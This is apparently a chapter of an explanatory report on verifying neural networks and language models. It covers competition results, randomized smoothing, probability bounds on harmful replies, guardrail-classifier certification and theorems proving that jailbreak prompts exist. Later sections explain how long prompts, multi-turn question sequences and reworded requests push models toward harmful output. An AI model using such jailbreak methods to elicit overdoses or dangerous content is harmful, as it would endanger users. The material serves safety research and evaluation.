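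### Properties of a whole operating region

Katz and colleagues could make much broader claims about the networks they verified, which were early prototypes for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and outputs advice to turn or stay on course. One property is that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Another is that it never does so when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course.

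These specifications give ranges for distances, angles and speeds, and cover every situation in those ranges. They don't use test images, so there is no sample that could be unrepresentative. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network within a limit of 116 seconds per combination, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. The original tests had taken from seconds to days, and some never finished.

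Such a specification has to describe the relevant inputs and the correct outputs in numbers. This is feasible for five flight measurements. But nobody can write down the ranges of colour values that make up "all photographs of a cat", so verification of image classifiers mostly deals with small regions around particular images.

One way around this is to let a second network generate the images. Another benchmark in the competition does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces a picture that the controller responds to. Several tools proved that the controller stays within its expected range for 59 of 60 regions of these inputs, and found a counterexample for the last. The proofs cover every picture the generator can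 produce from those 59 regions, but a real camera may produce pictures that the generator can't.

The same problem can arise when a proof relies on approximate physics. One benchmark on the stability of a drone's controller replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate the drone's motion. The two best tools each proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the other 12. The 68 proofs apply to the approximated motion. To extend them to the real drone, an engineer would need a separate argument that the approximation is close enough.

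### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* is another way to certify the region around an input, without analyzing the network's inner workings. It turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an input x, g runs f on many copies of x, each with different random noise added, and returns f's most common answer. The noise for each number in the input is usually drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

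Suppose f answers "cat" for a share p of all noisy copies of x, and p is more than one half. Then g answers "cat" for every input whose distance from x is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

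The formula comes from the worst case. Moving from x to an input at distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The share of "cat" answers falls fastest if the border between "cat" and everything else is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Then the share drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ gives the share of the bell curve below a point. The share of "cat" answers stays above one half until d reaches σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the guarantee is tight, so nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

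Nobody can try every noisy copy, so p has to be estimated from a sample. If 688 random copies all get the answer "cat", p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The certificate therefore has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and among 10,000 such certificates we should expect up to ten errors. More samples increase the radius slowly. If 100,000 copies all get the same answer, it grows only from 1.16 to about 1.9.

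This is a statistical guarantee, but it avoids the main weakness of failure rates from test sets. The tester generates the noise herself, so the samples are independent draws from the right distribution and she doesn't have to assume anything about what users will send.

The guarantee applies only to g, so f may still fail right next to x. To get the guarantee, a company has to deploy g, which means running f many times for each input. The certified region is a ball, which may not match the changes that matter. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have since used other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

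*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the same procedure to certify balls around failing inputs. Within each ball, g gives the same wrong answer for every input.

The method only needs to run the network, so it works for networks that are too large to analyse. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. No other method of certification was feasible on ImageNet at the time. In an image with 150,528 colour values, a radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by about a third of one 8-bit step, or a single value to change by half the scale.

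### The networks now within reach

Without smoothing, how large a network can verifiers handle? The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on five benchmarks in the 2026 competition.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered by each property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to between one and all 150,528 colour values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
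| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | changes of 1 to 15 steps to every colour value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of 1 step to every colour value | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | ranges of five flight measurements | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state within fixed limits | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The verifier settled every property of VGG16 but did not settle 77 properties of the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and even the vision transformers tested were simplified versions with only two or three layers.

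The benchmark's designers also removed the images that a basic method could verify, so 123 proofs out of 200 is the success rate on difficult cases. A random selection of images would probably give a higher rate.

Proofs also differ in how large a region of inputs they cover. A proof for VGG16 covers tiny changes to one photograph, and no tool proved anything about all photographs of a given object for a network of that size. The properties proved over a whole operating region mostly concern networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five.

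### How the competition checks answers

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs, so the organisers of a verification competition need a way to judge their answers, usually without knowing the right answer in advance. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that when two tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the one that reports a violation. It must supply a specific input. The organisers then run the network on that input themselves and ignore the output the tool recorded.

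A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero. A tool that guesses gains on average only if it is right more than 93.75 percent of the time. The 2026 competition kept these rules.

Nobody checks the proofs of absence in the same way, so a tool that wrongly reports a proof loses points only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This could have affected the vision transformer results, where a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties and received full marks, while the overall winner reported 123. On another image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties and the winner proved 127.

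ACT's method may suit these transformers particularly well, or some of its 200 proofs may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores. The benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all images for which a long search could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

Other benchmarks test soundness directly by using problems with known answers. The networks built from logical puzzles include 50 with a solution and 50 without. Four tools got all 100 right, but SuperSimple got 14 wrong. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples hidden where the usual searches tend to miss them. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, made its only recorded error of the competition on this benchmark, where NeuralSAT made eight.

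The total number of incorrect answers can mislead, because it includes counterexamples that proved invalid when the organisers ran them. A tool called Agate had 955, and its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. An invalid counterexample is a false report of failure, which is much less dangerous than a false proof of safety.

The runner-up, vibecheck, had no recorded errors in 3,108 answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so anyone relying on its proofs would be relying on code written in large part by a language model.

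If a verifier also produced a proof that a separate, simpler program could check, users would not have to trust the verifier's code. For the worked network, the last two rows of the table are such a proof, since anyone can confirm that the two ranges cover everything from 0 to 1 and that both lower bounds are correct. A proof for a large network could contain millions of ranges. Researchers have begun to build verifiers that produce checkable proofs, but both competition reports describe requiring such proofs as a long-term goal.

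### Exact arithmetic and rounded arithmetic

Even a flawless proof may apply to slightly different calculations from those the deployed program performs. Many verifiers treat the calculations as exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after nearly every step.

An extreme example shows what can go wrong. Take the network

y = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

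for x from 0.5 to 1. In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is always positive. But the common 32-bit format can only store every eighth whole number around 100 million. The computer rounds x + 100,000,000 back to 100,000,000, and y is zero for every x in the range. The property that the verifier proved for every input is false for every input in the running program.

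Nobody would train this network on purpose, and rounding errors in real networks are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is very close to the specification's limit. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the specification on one computer but not on another, because the two computers rounded differently.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. With no tolerance for rounding, they counted 62 incorrect answers in the main part of the competition. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by no more than a millionth, the number rose to 495, of which 437 came from SobolBox. Under this looser rule, a tool could lose points for a correct proof because another tool had found an input that almost violated the specification.

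Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample now refutes another tool's proof only if it violates the specification with no tolerance when the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the other tool's proof also stands. The organisers acknowledge that this doesn't settle which tool is right in such cases, because the fixed environment rounds too.

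Rounding can also introduce errors into the verifier's own calculations. If it computes a lower bound of 0.00000001 and the exact value is slightly below zero, it will report that it has proved a false claim. A verifier can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, though this makes it somewhat slower. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third in 2026, accounts for rounding, but only when it runs on an ordinary processor and not on a graphics chip.

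A developer can protect against both problems by proving a stronger result than the specification requires. In the worked network, y is at least 0.1 for every x from 0 to 1. Rounding changes the result of such a short calculation by less than a millionth, so y is also positive in the program that runs. For a network with millions of steps, she would need to prove a bound on the total rounding error, then prove that the output stays at least that far from the limit in the specification.

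## Verification of language models

The chain would like a proof that covers every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens to its website assistant, like the proof a verifier can give for the syrup network. The methods that worked for that network don't work for the assistant, for several reasons.

Language models are hard to verify partly because prompts are discrete. When weight is a numeric input, a verifier can check a whole range of values at once, but no prompt lies between "44 pounds" and "44 kilograms".

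The output is also hard to specify. An overdose is unusually easy to specify, but nobody has an exact rule for "harmful" or "toxic". Researchers instead use a program that classifies each reply, such as a list of forbidden words or a trained classifier. They call this program an *oracle*, and their proofs hold only for its classifications.

Size is another obstacle. Verifiers already struggle with some image classifiers of 76,000 parameters, and a small language model has 4 billion.

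A language model's reply is random, and almost any reply has some chance of appearing, so researchers usually can't prove that the assistant *never* overstates a dose. They instead try to prove how likely a bad reply is, and they simplify the task by examining only one prompt, one layer or a random sample.

### Every reply to one prompt

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's reply to a single prompt is acceptable. The verifier treats the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. One run of the network on the prompt and an unfinished reply gives the probability of every possible next token, so it can calculate how likely each branch is without sampling.

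Suppose the pharmacy assistant answers the question about the 44-pound child in a few words, and each word is one token. The first word is "300" with probability 0.6, "660" with probability 0.2 and "Ask" with probability 0.2. After following each branch a little further, the verifier has this tree:

| Reply | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "300 milligrams" | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | acceptable |
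| "300", then anything else | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | unexplored |
| "660 milligrams" | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 | violating |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | acceptable |
| "Ask", then anything else | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | unexplored |

The acceptable replies have a total probability of 0.7, the violating one has probability 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 is unexplored. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.7, if every unexplored reply is bad, and 0.8, if they are all acceptable. The elicitation probability of an overdose is between 0.2 and 0.3. Unlike a 95 percent confidence interval, these bounds are certain, because no sampling is involved.

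BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished reply. Any other order would also give correct bounds, but Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the network to resolve everything more probable than a chosen tolerance. The user can stop at any time and still have valid bounds.

The guarantee covers every reply the model could give to one prompt, including replies nobody has seen. It doesn't extend to other prompts, so a good result for the 44-pound child doesn't guarantee one for the 45-pound child.

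### Five models and a rival that samples

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9, and safe otherwise. This definition of "safe" is lenient, since it allows an unacceptable reply up to one time in ten. The pharmacy's prompt is certified risky because the upper bound on its probability of an acceptable reply is 0.8.

They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama-3.3-70B. The three tasks, with 300 prompts each, were to complete an email address that might have been leaked, continue code at a point where a security flaw was likely, and finish a sentence that invited toxic language. Every prompt came with standing instructions written to encourage bad behaviour.

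The team compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples whole replies and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as the sampling verifier did across all five models, with less than a quarter as many runs of the network. On code, BEAVER certified 592 cases and the sampling verifier 485. On email addresses, the counts were 768 and 769, but the sampling verifier needed 13 times as many runs. Sampling does worst on toxicity because a model can be toxic in many different wordings, so each sampled reply adds very little probability to the total.

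The 7.6 figure comes from comparing two methods that both aim for certainty. An ordinary estimate from samples would have found most of the same risk. On the toxicity task, Gemma-3-12B's replies were toxic at least 68 percent of the time on average. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for at least 78 replies of up to 32 tokens, and about 53 of those would be toxic for a prompt with that average rate. A standard confidence interval would then put the rate above 50 percent, far over the 10 percent threshold for a risky prompt. A tester who can accept a small chance of error therefore gains much less from BEAVER than one would expect from the 7.6 figure.

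The replies in these tests were also short, with limits of 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks. The number of branches grows quickly with length, and each tenfold reduction in the tolerance required five to seven times as many runs. Polite refusals are hard to certify because a model can word them in many ways. In a separate experiment with two reasoning models, the team looked at cases in which the model's written reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified the final answer as safe in 45 of 103 cases for one model and in one of 301 for the other. Most of the rest remained undecided.

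The pharmacy needs much tighter bounds than these. To save time and memory, BEAVER discards the least likely branches and counts them as unexplored. On the code task, the discarded branches had an average probability of 2.4 percent, so the upper bound on violations could not average less than that. An overdose rate of one in 4,000 would be undetectable at these settings.

### From one prompt to a list of prompts

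Wadhwa and colleagues combined the verifier with random sampling to draw conclusions about prompts they had not examined. For each task, they generated a list of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts by pairing a few dozen requests with many versions of the hostile instructions. They drew 300 prompts at random from the list, ran BEAVER on each, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of the whole list that BEAVER would certify as risky. They counted undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower end of the interval is also a valid lower bound on the share that is actually risky.

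For every model, at least 42 percent of the email prompts are risky, with 95 percent confidence. The paper's introduction extends this figure to all tasks, but the results don't support that. The lowest bound is 27 percent on code and 14 percent on toxicity, for Qwen3-4B.

These figures apply only to the generated lists. The toxicity list contains 5,000 prompts but only 50 different requests, so the interval doesn't cover any other request. The lists are short enough to check completely. At the average speed the team reports, running all 4,096 code prompts would take a little over five hours per model. That would replace the confidence interval with an exact count of the prompts on the list that BEAVER certifies as risky, but it wouldn't cover prompts outside the list either.

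### A bound that works in one direction

BEAVER examines likely replies first, so it may never reach a very unlikely one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the same kind of tree specifically for harmful replies. If the search finds harmful replies with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, none of which is the beginning of another, the total probability p of a harmful reply satisfies

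p ≥ p₁ + p₂ + …

In the pharmacy's tree, a search that had found only "660 milligrams" would prove that the probability of an overdose is at least 0.2. The search would not rule out a probability of 0.9, because it does not count the acceptable replies.

To decide where to look, the method collects 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and computes the difference between their average internal vectors. It then favours branches whose vectors point in the harmful direction. This is a heuristic, but a poor direction can't make the bound wrong. The search would find fewer harmful replies, so the bound would be lower.

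In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for the ingredients of an explosive and counted a reply as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, random sampling found no harmful reply, but their search proved that the probability of one is at least 4 in 10 million. In another experiment, with Phi-4, one of the proven lower bounds was 3.6 × 10^-34, which is valid but useless to a developer. The test for harm is also crude, because it would count a reply that names one of the chemicals in a warning.

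In a later revision of their paper, Wadhwa and colleagues call this method the closest to their own, but object that it can show a model to be unsafe but never safe. This is true of the bounds that are certain. Nazeri and colleagues also compute upper bounds, but these come from random samples and hold only at a stated confidence level. In the experiment with Llama, the 95 percent upper bound was about 5 percent, which would be enough to call the prompt safe with 95 percent confidence under Wadhwa and colleagues' threshold of 10 percent.

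Wadhwa and colleagues also compared the two methods on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. BEAVER certified 92 of the 200 cases as risky and 43 as safe, while the one-sided method certified 51 as risky and cannot certify any as safe. But they wrote their own implementation of the one-sided method, and the test suited BEAVER, because proving that violations exceed 10 percent requires finding the likely ones. A harmful reply with a probability of 4 in 10 million would have stayed in the part BEAVER left unexplored, and a developer worried about rare catastrophes might care about that reply most.

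### Boxes around harmful examples

A *guardrail classifier* screens text for dangerous content, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. It gives each text a single score, so it is a more promising target for verification than a model that generates text.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each one, the earlier layers turn the text into a vector x, and the last layer computes

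z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b,

where the weights w and the constant b are fixed. It converts z into a score between 0 and 1 that rises with z, and the classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. The team verified only this last layer.

To specify what each classifier should flag, the team ran 10,000 texts labelled as harmful through it, recorded their vectors, rotated the axes to fit the data and drew the smallest box that contained all the vectors. The team also tried sorting the vectors into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. A classifier meets the specification if it flags every vector in the box.

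Checking a box takes a single calculation. The lowest z is at the corner where every coordinate with a positive weight is as small as possible and every coordinate with a negative weight is as large as possible. If the classifier flags that corner, it flags every input in the box.

Suppose each text has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier flags a text if z = x₁ + 3x₂ is above 6. Four harmful examples have the vectors (1, 2), (7, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 3). Their values of z are 7, 13, 7 and 13, so the classifier correctly flags them all. But the box around them runs from 1 to 7 in x₁ and from 1 to 3 in x₂, and its lowest corner, (1, 1), is a counterexample because its z is only 4.

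Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples for all three classifiers, with one box or several, at both thresholds they tried. When they used several boxes, they don't report how many contained a counterexample. They conclude that all three classifiers have "safety holes", but they couldn't turn any of the counterexamples back into text.

### Whether a failing text exists

A counterexample of this kind is a vector, not text a customer could send. It indicates a real failure only if some text produces that vector, or another low-scoring vector in the box, and that text is harmful. The calculation does not establish either condition.

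Each text produces one vector, and there may be no text whose vector is near the lowest corner. For Llama-3.1-8B, that corner combines the worst values of 4,096 coordinates, which may never occur together. The simplest bound on the small ReLU network had the same weakness. A text whose vector was near the corner might also be harmless. The box for GPT-2 contained the vectors of at least 44 of the 100 harmless texts that the team used to check it, and those texts should score low.

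Failing texts do exist, but the team found them by ordinary testing. When it ran the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful examples, the lowest scores were 0.07 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. The main thresholds were 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. Anyone who accepts that these texts are harmful has a witness for each classifier. The single box encloses all 10,000 examples, including the ones that the classifier missed, so it was bound to contain a counterexample before anyone did the calculation. (This doesn't necessarily hold for the clusters, because the sorting method can leave unusual examples out of every box.)

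Kezins and colleagues cite the missed examples as confirmation that the counterexamples are more than an artefact of the boxes. The missed examples confirm that the classifiers fail on some texts, but they are not evidence that any text corresponds to the lowest corner. The calculation adds no further evidence that failing texts exist.

A positive result would have been much more valuable, because a classifier that flags the lowest corner also flags every text whose vector falls in the box, including texts nobody has tried. Even then, the proof would not have covered harmful texts whose vectors fall outside the box. To see how well the boxes generalise, the team drew them around 9,900 examples and checked 100 others. For the Llama classifier, the single box contained only 23 percent of the new harmful texts, and several boxes together contained at most 28 percent.

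The Llama classifier also shows how little a clean test result can mean. It flagged all 100 harmful texts in its test, but by the rule of three its miss rate could still have been as high as 3 percent, and it then missed several of the 10,000.

### Replacing the box with a bell curve

The team also tried a softer specification. It fitted one or more multidimensional bell curves to the harmful vectors and calculated what share of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag. For a single curve, z itself follows a bell curve, so the share is

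1 − Φ((t − m)/s),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of z, and t is the value of z at the threshold. At the main threshold, the result was 90 percent for GPT-2, 80 percent for Llama and 55 percent for BERT. At a more cautious threshold, GPT-2 rose to 98 percent and BERT to 100 percent. For Llama the two thresholds are the same.

These percentages are exact for the fitted curves, but harmful texts may not follow the curves. At the main threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test texts and Llama flagged all 100, far more than the 55 and 80 percent from the curves. The team chose the thresholds using those same 100 texts, which inflates the results a little, but probably not enough to explain the gap. More likely, the curves fit badly. Counting how many of the 10,000 examples each classifier flags would be simpler and would not depend on the fit.

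*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) puts a Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. The method assumes that the test prompts are independent draws from the distribution of malicious prompts, but real attackers keep changing that distribution.

### Certificates over conversations

A person can also lead a model towards a bad reply over several messages that each look innocent. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) estimate this risk with a graph in which each node is a question and lines connect questions with similar meanings. They generate random conversations by following a rule for moving around the graph, then run a sample of these on a model. A judge based on ChatGPT marks the catastrophic replies, and the team uses the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate lower and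 upper bounds on the probability of a catastrophic reply.

The researchers used several rules for generating conversations. One draws questions independently, another follows connected questions through the graph, and a third steers towards a harmful question based on the conversation so far.

The rule for choosing questions can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose the pharmacy's graph has 100 questions, each connected to four others, and the assistant overstates a dose only when question B comes straight after the related question A. In a conversation of two independently drawn questions, the chance of this is 1/100 × 1/100, or 0.01 percent. If the second question is always a random neighbour of the first, the chance is 1/100 × 1/4, or 0.25 percent. Someone who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time by asking A and then B. Three testers could therefore all correctly certify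 the same assistant, with failure rates of about 0.01, 0.25 and 100 percent.

Some of the researchers describe the results in an article on a University of Washington website, also called *How catastrophic is your LLM?*. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier did better than the other models tested, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worse. Nova Premier is made by Amazon, where part of the team works. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound for conversations about cybercrime was over 70 percent under one of the distributions.

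Nobody can have run most of the bad conversations in so large a set, but the bound applies to the judge's verdicts, which may be wrong. If the judge caught every catastrophic reply but also flagged 10 percent of the others, a measured rate of 70 percent would mean a true rate of about 67 percent. A measured rate of 12 percent would mean a true rate of about 2 percent, so judge errors matter much more for the safer models.

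*Lumos* (2025) makes the choice of distribution easier to inspect. The tester writes the distribution as a short program, which generates the samples for the certificate. The paper's examples include the question graph of Wang and colleagues. A reader can see from the program which conversations the certificate covers, but still has to judge whether real users talk like that.

Certifying each message separately avoids sampling whole conversations, but the guarantee weakens as the conversation gets longer. If the only guarantee is that each reply is acceptable with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever came before, the guarantee that all replies are acceptable is 0.99^20, or 82 percent, for 20 replies and 37 percent for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping similar stages of a conversation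 and bounding the risk within each group and at each move between groups.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Inputs covered | Outputs covered | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues, single prompt | the one prompt examined | every reply, cut off at 16 or 32 tokens, at temperature 1 | certain lower and upper bounds |
| Wadhwa and colleagues, list of prompts | random draws from a list of 4,096 to 10,000 prompts | the same | lower bound on the share of risky prompts, with 95% confidence |
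| Nazeri and colleagues | the one prompt examined | replies of up to 128 tokens, at the chosen sampling settings | certain lower bound on harm, statistical upper bound |
| Kezins and colleagues, boxes | every vector in the box, whether or not any text produces it | the classifier's score | certain |
| Kezins and colleagues, bell curves | vectors drawn from the fitted curves | the classifier's score | exact for the fitted curves only |
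| *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* | malicious prompts from the same distribution as the sample | the guardrail's verdict | upper bound on missed attacks, at a chosen confidence |
| Wang and colleagues | conversations drawn by a chosen rule from a graph of questions | replies, as the judge marks them | lower and upper bounds, at a chosen confidence |

None of these guarantees covers every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens. The pharmacy could get around this without a better verifier by replacing free text with the form that allows only 480 inputs. BEAVER could then examine them all, which would take about three minutes at the speed Wadhwa and colleagues measured for their 16-token replies.

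The chain would then have guaranteed bounds on the probability of an overdose for every input a customer can submit. To prove that this probability is below one in 1,000, BEAVER would have to confirm, for each input, acceptable replies whose probabilities add up to more than 99.9 percent. That is unrealistic if the assistant can phrase its advice in thousands of ways, but it may be feasible if the standing instructions get it to reply with only a number.

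## Proofs that failing inputs exist without an example

A verifier tries to prove that no input fails. Other proofs establish that some input fails without identifying it. Suppose the pharmacy's syrup program can return only ten different doses, but the reference table has a different dose for each of twelve weight bands. The program can be right for at most ten bands, so it gets at least two wrong. We know this without running the program, but we don't know which bands it gets wrong.

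Such a proof depends on its assumptions. If the program can return twelve doses, or if the table repeats some doses, there may be no failure. Anyone can check these assumptions for the syrup program in a few minutes, but those behind similar theorems about language models are much harder to check.

### How a prompt can bring out bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that every language model of a certain kind has prompts that make it misbehave. They treat the model as a mixture of two text generators, as if it picked one at random and used it for the whole text. Suppose one of the pharmacy assistant's generators is careful about doses and the other is reckless. The chance of picking the reckless one is α, say one in a million.

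A prompt changes these odds. If it reads like text from the reckless generator, the next sentence will probably come from that generator too. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the prompt are

α/(1 − α) · P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt),

where P₋(prompt) is the probability that the reckless generator would produce that prompt, and P₊(prompt) is the same for the careful one.

Suppose the reckless generator is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the alternative to produce each sentence of the prompt, so that each sentence adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the odds. For the reckless generator's weight to reach 99 percent, the odds have to rise from one in a million to 99 to 1. That is a factor of 99 million, whose natural logarithm is 18.4, so it takes 19 sentences. The weight is only 2 percent after ten sentences, 55 percent after 14, and 98.5 percent after 18.

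Better training helps surprisingly little here. If the developer makes α a thousand times smaller, an attacker needs only about seven more sentences.

### The exact conditions

For the theorem, Wolf and colleagues give each sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). They assume three things about the model:

- Its probability for every text is αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, with α above zero.
- After any prompt at all, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most γ, a fixed negative number.
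- However long a text from P₋ already is, its next sentence adds more than β units of evidence for P₋ on average, where β is a fixed positive number.

Then for any ε above zero, there is a prompt after which the model's own next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The prompt needs about

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. With α at one in a million, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 20.

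The proof uses averaging to show that the prompt exists, without identifying it. Texts of n sentences from P₋ carry more than nβ units of evidence on average, so at least one of them must carry that much.

The conclusion covers only the next sentence, so it is narrower than "any jailbreak will work", and if γ is −0.1, many of those sentences may be harmless. The prompt also need not contain a parent's question and may well be 20 sentences of reckless dosing advice. For a chain concerned with parents, such a prompt belongs outside X for the same reason as one that dictates the overdose.

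### Whether real models meet the conditions

As Wolf and colleagues point out, anyone can split a model's distribution into a better and a worse part, for instance by the source of the training text. It is much less clear that the worse part stays bad after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the better part however long the text gets.

An assistant could state an overdose in one sentence out of a thousand, at random, whatever the text before it. Overdoses would then have a positive probability, but no prompt would make them more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this assistant, because it has no fixed-weight part that stays reckless. So the theorem requires more than a positive probability of bad behaviour, although a reader of the paper's abstract could easily think that was enough. Real language models respond to the text before them, which makes them more vulnerable than this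 imaginary assistant, but that alone doesn't show that they meet the theorem's other conditions.

Nobody knows how to extract the two parts from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had trained to be disagreeable as a substitute. Measured against the original, the copy's text carried about 20 units of evidence per sentence. When they fed this text to the original model, it began to turn disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what their formula predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

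These prompts are actual failing inputs, so we no longer need the theorem to show that such inputs exist for this model and this behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the model is a mixture of the kind the theorem requires, because a model that simply tends to continue in the style of its prompt would probably do the same.

### Short prompts and outside filters

Even if the conditions hold, the prompt may be too long for the input space. The pharmacy's limit of 1,000 tokens allows 50 sentences of 20 tokens each, so the 20 sentences from the example fit. If β were 0.1 instead of 1, the formula would give 198 sentences, more than the limit allows, and the theorem would not establish that any prompt in X fails. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a length limit could in theory serve as a guardrail, but the limit doesn't prove that the assistant is safe, because their formula gives a sufficient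 length and a shorter prompt might also work.

The theorem is also about what the model writes, which may differ from what the customer sees. The chain could add a separate program that checks the dose in every reply against the table and blocks any reply with a dose above the maximum. If that program makes no mistakes, no prompt can cause a customer to see a dose above the maximum.

Wolf and colleagues consider one addition of this kind, in which the developer samples n replies and shows the best one. They calculate that the attacker then needs only (ln n)/β more sentences, or about five for n = 100 and β = 1. This result seems to hold only if the generator's replies are bad nearly every time. If a quarter of its replies are acceptable, its average score can still be negative, but ten independent replies will include at least one acceptable reply 94 percent of the time.

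Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They split each prompt into a concept, such as how to build a bomb, and the wording around it. They assume that safety training leaves harmful replies possible, and that an attacker who changes only the wording can move the model's output probabilities a certain distance towards those replies. Some wording then probably raises the total probability of a harmful reply to at least a small threshold, unless the training has made the model extremely safe. The result depends heavily on the assumption about how far the attacker can move the probabilities, and that assumption is close to what a sceptic would want proved.

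Safety training is still useful under both theorems, because a developer can make prompts that defeat it rarer and harder to find, even if some such prompt always exists. Su and colleagues also propose a change to a common training method that lowered the average attack success rate on one set of harmful requests from 42 to 37 percent.

### Errors close to most images

Theorems about image classifiers start from a known error rate and show that most images a classifier gets right are close to one it gets wrong.

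The simplest bound assumes that every number in the input comes independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let μ be the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains in detail, the share of inputs within a distance d of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + d/σ).

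This is the same bell-curve calculation as in randomized smoothing. No arrangement of the errors puts fewer inputs close to an error than one where all the errors lie on one side of a flat border.

With an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33σ of an error, and at least 99 percent lie within 4.65σ. These distances are small for inputs with 150,528 colour values, because two random inputs of that size are typically about 549σ apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only increases the first distance from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

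The number of dimensions explains the contrast. Two random inputs differ a little in each of the 150,528 values, and these differences add up, while an input only has to move in one direction to cross a flat border.

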